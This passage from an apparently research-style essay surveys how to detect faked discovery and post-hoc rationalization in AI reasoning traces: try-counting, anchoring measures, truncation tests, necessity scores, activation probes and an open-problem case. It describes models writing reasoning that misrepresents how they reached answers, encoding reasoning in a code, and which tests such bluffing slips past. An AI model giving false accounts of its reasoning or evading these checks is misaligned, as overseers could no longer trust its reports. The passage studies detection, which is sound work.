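| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |

The three Qwen drops are too small to mean much individually, but a loss of 11 questions out of 30 is large. Training on any 800 traces may cause some loss, but in the same lead authors' work on self-distillation, the 7B DeepSeek model lost only about 4 points when trained on its ordinary traces.

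These writers had not seen the answers. They only wrote as if they had no doubts, and their students still got worse. So a confident style could cause at least some of the harm from traces whose writers had seen the answers.

Adding doubt can also help. Kim and colleagues took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Continuing without the phrase also rescued some attempts that were cut early, but almost none that were missing only the last tenth. The phrase still helped with those. It contains no information about where the mistake is, so the model must have been able to find some mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise have looked for. But the experimenters had privileged information too, because they knew which attempts had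 failed. A model in use wouldn't know this, so it would have to express doubt about right and wrong attempts alike.

In practice, models do doubt their reasoning when no visible error prompts them to. Among such doubts that led to a correction or a check, only about a quarter occurred in reasoning that had gone wrong. The other three quarters were unnecessary, but they may be worth accepting, because a model has no other reason to go back when a wrong step looks fine.

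Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough. If each expression of doubt lowers the uncertainty about the answer by at least $\delta$, and one occurs at any step with probability at least $\rho$, then the expected number of steps until the uncertainty falls from $H_0$ to a low level $\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{H_0-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

With ten equally likely answers ($H_0=2.3$), $\eta=0.3$, $\rho=0.02$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 1,000 steps. But the proof assumes that doubt always helps, which is the point in dispute. It also measures the model's confidence, which is high even when the model is bluffing.

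Phrases of doubt can be useful in one model and merely stylistic in another. LIMO, a public set of 800 reasoning traces, contains "wait" 77 times per trace on average. Training on it multiplied the AIME scores of some Qwen models by up to 2.6, but made other models of similar size and starting accuracy much worse. Before training, the models that improved already gave such words a reasonable probability at the points where the traces used them, even if they seldom produced them. The other models gave the words a low probability, and 800 examples were not enough to teach them when doubt is useful.

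## How faked discovery can be detected

A writer can easily copy words like "wait" and "maybe" without searching for the answer, so a test for faked discovery has to compare the text with something else. The simplest test needs only the transcripts and a count of the possible answers. More demanding tests need the answer the demonstrator saw, the ability to rerun the student on altered text, access to the student's internal numbers, or a problem that nobody has solved.

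### Counting the tries

Suppose each lock has a three-digit code, all 1,000 codes are equally likely, and each transcript shows at most five tries. Five tries test at most five of the 1,000 codes, so search can open at most 0.5% of the locks. With $k$ tries and $N$ equally likely possibilities, the limit is $k/N$.

In 100 transcripts, we would therefore expect half a success. If 30 of them end with an open lock, the probability that search alone did it is about

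$$\binom{100}{30}\times0.005^{30}\times0.995^{70}\approx2\times10^{-44}.$$

So some information came from outside the transcripts, however convincing the tries look. A demonstrator who knows the code can stage four failures before entering it, but these failures don't make 30 successes any more likely to happen by chance.

The count has to include discarded transcripts. About 30 of 6,000 honest searches would succeed, and deleting all but 70 of the failures would leave the same 100 transcripts. A correctness filter deletes every failure, so filtered data always look impossibly successful. The test shows that something besides the recorded tries produced the success rate, but it can't distinguish a demonstrator who had the code from a filter that selected for successful tries.

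The limit of $k/N$ also holds only if each failed try rules out just one code. If the lock indicates "higher" or "lower" after each try, five tries can cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 codes, and the limit rises to 3.1%. If each of the three dials clicks on its correct digit, a searcher can test all three dials at once. Five tries then open $(5/10)^3=12.5\%$ of the locks and eight tries open 51%. An honest searcher with eight tries could therefore easily open 30 locks in 100, and an investigator who didn't know about the clicks would accuse them of cheating.

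Success in few tries is strong evidence of faked discovery only where trying is the only way to find the answer, as with a random code or a good hash. In mathematics, the problem determines its answer, and reasoning can narrow down the options before the model writes any of them down. Answers on the AIME exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 times, yet models that haven't been told the answers get most of them right on the first try. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues likewise finds strong moves without examining any continuations.

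Developers can test a student by giving it locks with fresh random codes, having a program check its tries, and comparing the locks it opens with the locks it reports having opened. If it reports success in 40% of the transcripts after five tries each, nearly all of those reports are false. If it really opens 40% of the locks, the codes have leaked. However, a student might pass this test and still bluff in mathematics, because a bad step in a proof is easier to miss than a failed try at a lock.

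### How much a trace depends on the answer

Most reasoning traces aren't lists of tries, but an investigator who has the answer can look for its influence on the text. For example, Lee and colleagues' answer-first rate measures how often the answer appears suspiciously early. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three more measures of this influence, which it calls anchoring. Below, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer the writer saw, and $R$ is the trace.

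Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

$$\mathcal A_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\big(\mathrm{tf}_R(w),\mathrm{tf}_A(w)\big)}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\mathrm{tf}_A(w)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}$ counts how often a word $w$ occurs in a text, and $\mathrm{idf}$ gives more weight to rare words. The sums leave out common words such as "the" and words that are already in the question. If an answer's only distinctive words are "Lisbon" and "Porto", both words have equal weight, and the trace mentions only Lisbon, the score is one half.

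Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token. The uncertainty is the entropy $H$, the average log-loss that the model expects by its own probabilities. It is zero if the model is certain and $\ln 10=2.30$ if ten tokens are equally likely. The measure averages the reduction over the trace:

$$\mathcal A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\,|\,Q,R_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\,|\,Q,A,R_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

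where $R_{<t}$ is the trace before token $t$. To save computation, Peng and colleagues evaluated it at only five points in each trace.

Probabilistic anchoring runs the other way and measures how much the trace helps a model predict the answer. If $\ell(A|C)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in context $C$, then

$$\mathcal A_{\text{prob}}=\frac{\ell(A\,|\,Q,R)-\ell(A\,|\,Q)}{-\ell(A\,|\,Q)},$$

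with negative values set to zero. If the average loss on the answer is 2.0 given the question and 1.5 given the trace as well, the score is 0.25.

A good derivation also makes its answer predictable. A trace that works out $17\times6$ makes 102 nearly certain, whether or not its writer saw 102 beforehand. The scores therefore mean little without answer-blind traces for comparison. Peng and colleagues made this comparison on open-ended chat requests, where the "answer" is a whole response that nobody could anticipate word for word. Answer-blind traces removed only about 0.3% of the loss on the response, while typical answer-shown traces removed 5.6%. Average entropy fell by 0.02 with answer-blind traces and by 0.33 with answer-shown ones. I expect a much smaller gap for short mathematical answers.

 

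Trajectory anchoring is an average, so it can miss a single decisive line. If one token in a trace of 1,000 reveals a one-digit code, it adds only 0.0023 to the score. Yet Lee and colleagues found that deleting one short line recovered most of the points their student had lost. Trajectory anchoring also relies on entropy, which measures how confident a model is but not which option it favors. Suppose a model gives "substitution" a probability of 90% and "parts" 10% without the answer, and the reverse with it. The answer has changed the model's choice of method, but the entropy is the same. KL divergence would detect the change. Peng and colleagues computed that too, and their methods ranked in nearly the same order.

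### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a stronger version that included threats. The table shows their scores, from 0 to 100, for traces by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Answer-blind traces score at or near 0.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
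|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer reduces the overlap in words slightly but gives the answer more influence on the choice of each token, because a model that has to avoid the answer must keep track of it. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more because they are trying not to.

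The evidence that hiding the answer backfires is thinner than the table suggests. Only one of the two deeper measures got worse, while probabilistic anchoring fell a little. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only about one point. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, based on the shape of the entropy curve along a trace, and seemed to show the same effect. Most of that effect disappeared after a comparison with answer-blind traces, and the measure depended heavily on length, so Peng and colleagues dropped it.

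Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a similar instruction, which removed most of the harm to their student. Their answers were mostly single numbers, which give a writer little to borrow while working toward the answer, whereas a complete response can influence every paragraph. Their prompt also asked for a derivation, not just concealment. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

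In the skeleton method, the writer sees the question and the answer, and first produces an outline to aim at instead of the answer. Each step in the outline has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short purpose that omits the result ("calculate the ratio", but not "calculate 0.5"). The writer then produces the full reasoning from this outline, with the answer still in view.

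Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much the outline can reveal about the answer. A choice among eight labels carries at most 3 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a coin toss, so the labels of a ten-step outline carry at most 30 bits, plus whatever the stated purposes reveal. This is far less than a page of text carries, but a three-digit number needs only about 10 bits, so the limit doesn't prevent an outline from revealing a short answer. The limit also doesn't cover the second stage, where the writer can look at the answer directly.

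The next table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on each kind of trace. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge consists of conversations with several turns. For the last row, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the writer to keep to the skeleton format.

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
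| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The untrained model scored 70.0 on AIME, so training on even the best traces lowered its score by about 26 points. Peng and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a lack of competition mathematics in the training requests.

The anchoring scores predict these results only loosely. Hiding the answer raised trajectory anchoring, yet the student did better on ArenaHard and two further tests, and worse only in long conversations. The skeleton's gains may come partly from better organised text. In a smaller experiment on ArenaHard, students trained on ordinary answer-blind traces scored 45.2, those trained on answer-shown traces 44.0, on skeleton traces 48.2, and on skeleton traces by the fine-tuned writer 55.1. Removing the influence of the answer should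 at most bring a student up to the answer-blind score, so something else must account for the gains above it, possibly the high quality of the responses that the traces led to.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Anchoring measures apply to training data. A student working alone has no answer to be anchored to, but researchers can test it by changing its text and seeing whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. If that answer already matches the final one, the model didn't need the remaining sentences to reach it.

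The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

In a second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the change from 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, which shows that it was clearly using the altered reasoning. The eight tests ranked in almost the same order with inserted mistakes as with truncation.

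If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is truncated, that doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful. On the easiest science questions, the assistant scored 96% with or without a chain of thought. Someone who knows why metal conducts heat can give the correct reason without writing it down first. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. They also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most tasks, perhaps because they could do more of it without writing it out.

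Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret in newer models. The chains of thought in 2023 averaged four sentences, while current ones can run to thousands of tokens and often revisit earlier steps. If the model's answer doesn't change, it may have noticed and repaired the mistake, or it may have ignored its text. The two interventions can also give conflicting results. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, pasted reasoning determined the model's move, but in normal runs the model had usually settled on a move halfway through.

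The more serious problem is that a bluffing student can pass both tests. The students in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments picked the first point of a path at random and then followed that path to the end. Cutting off the text before that point changes the answer, and so does replacing the point with another. The answer depends completely on the student's text, even though that text is based on a guess.

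### Models trained to reason after the fact

Nobody can say for certain whether an ordinary model's reasoning is genuine, so it is hard to check whether a test for faked reasoning works. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, got around this by training models to have known faults. They used three kinds of puzzle, including finding the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros. A small Qwen3 model solved these puzzles less than 20% of the time without a chain of thought and more than 90% of the time with one.

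Researchers trained four versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The first learned from normal reasoning. The second, the post-hoc version, had the answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning for it. The third learned to write its reasoning in a code, and the fourth wrote reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving its answer.

Their necessity score compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, $p_1$, with the probability when the prompt forbids reasoning, $p_0$:

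$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\ln p_1-\ln p_0}{-(\ln p_1+\ln p_0)}.$$

The necessity score is near 1 if the answer would be very unlikely without the reasoning and 0 if the reasoning makes no difference. Two similar scores measure the effect of replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase or with text about another puzzle. The necessity score identified the post-hoc model, more clearly as training went on. The paraphrase score identified the model that wrote in code, although that signal faded later in training, and the irrelevant-text score identified the model that wrote about other puzzles.

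This success is weak evidence that the test would work on students of informed demonstrators. The post-hoc model had the answer in its prompt throughout the test, so it could repeat the answer even when Liu and colleagues forbade it to reason. A student in use is not given the answer, so it can score high even when its reasoning is only a guess. Suppose a student faces a lock with ten possible codes, writes a confident deduction that ends in 7, and answers 7 with a probability of 99%. Without the text, it would have given 7 a probability of 10%. Its necessity score is 0.99, almost the maximum.

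The score is also a ratio of logarithms, which can make small effects look large. Reasoning that raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 90% scores 0.91, and reasoning that raises it from 90% to 99% scores 0.83. In the second case, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without the reasoning.

### Looking inside the student

If a student settles on an answer before it writes anything, its internal numbers, or activations, may contain that answer. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read it from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a particularly simple one for yes-or-no questions:

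1. Record the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:".
2. Average them over the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and separately over those it answered with no.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
4. On new questions, check whether activations that point further in this direction precede a yes more often.

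The order of the options (A) and (B) is random, so the probe can't succeed by predicting a letter. It could still succeed by detecting the type of question. If questions about sport usually have the answer yes, a probe that detects sport will predict many answers correctly, even if the model hasn't computed an answer yet.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to look for the influence of a hint, such as a user's remark favouring one option. The probes try to recover the hinted option from the model's activations, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. In an example with a Qwen model, the probe did well at the start of the reasoning, worse in the middle, and better again towards the end. The paper interprets this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, when a model follows the hint, the hinted option is also its answer, so a late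 probe may partly be detecting the answer.

Probes also can't show by themselves that a model uses the information they detect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about its own probes, which test whether information is present, whether or not it affects the prediction. To learn whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see if the answer changes.

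Finding the student's answer with a probe before the first word is written doesn't distinguish a guess from a silent calculation, since both can fix the answer that early. Accuracy helps separate them. If the answers a probe can read in advance are right far more often than chance, the student has probably worked something out. If they are right only as often as chance, the student has guessed, and any derivation that follows played no part in reaching the answer.

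### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't copy an answer that nobody had. In October 2026, a model found such an answer to a question about ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. ECDSA uses mathematical curves, and some of their parameters come from scrambling a number called a seed with a hash function. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds for curves that became a federal standard in 2000, but didn't explain where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that an employee named Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke about himself and a colleague. The colleague, who wrote the program, had reportedly forgotten the details.

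The story was wrong. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to check it. Starting the generator from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 produces the seed of the most familiar curve, P-256, as the 1,842nd candidate.

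Several of the standard's seeds turned up among the candidates, and a lucky guess can't explain this match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 8,000 candidates for each second make about $5\times10^{11}$ seeds. There are $2^{160}$ possible seeds, or about $1.5\times10^{48}$, so the chance of finding a given one by accident is around $3\times10^{-37}$.

An informed demonstrator can't explain the model's discovery either. Solinas had died in 2023, nobody had published the answer, and the text available for training suggested that the seeds came from a joke. A model that copied what experts had written would have kept hashing phrases. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who posed the problem didn't mention the joke theory, which may have spared the model a dead end.

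InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the model testing 34 combinations of generators and pieces of data during its search. A useful clue was that certain leading bits were always zero, which fits the 31-bit output of an old generator. When a model searches by running programs, a log of those runs is better evidence than the model's own account, because the log also records what failed.

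The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. But this doesn't affect the match for the seeds that the standard does contain.

Solving an open problem shows that a model can find something new, but not that it usually does, or that its written reasoning describes how it did. Each problem also works as a test only once, because models trained after October 2026 may have read the answer. It can also be hard to establish that nobody knows the answer. Cleo's readers, for example, thought that a stranger had asked the question. The seeds are a stronger case because specialists had looked for years, money was on offer, and the accepted answer was false.

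### Which test finds what

| Test | What it needs | Fakery in the data | Fakery in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tries | Every transcript and the number of possibilities | Found, if only trying can narrow the options | Found, on fresh random codes |
| Anchoring measures | The answer, answer-blind traces and a model's probabilities | Found on average, but single lines can escape | Not tested |
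| Cutting or altering the text | Further runs of the student | Not tested | Found only if the answer came before the text |
| Internal probes | The student's activations | Not tested | An early answer, which may be a guess or a calculation |
| Open problems | A checkable problem without a known answer | Not tested | Copied answers ruled out, but not false accounts of the search |

None of these tests reliably catches a student that guesses the key step of an ordinary mathematics problem partway through its text, happens to be right, and continues with valid algebra. Counting tries doesn't work because the problem has too much structure. The later text does depend on the guess, so testing for that dependence doesn't help, and a probe at the start finds nothing because the student hasn't guessed yet. An investigator would have to run the student many times on the same problem, collect the attempts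 where it guessed wrong, and see whether it turns back or continues just as confidently to a wrong answer.
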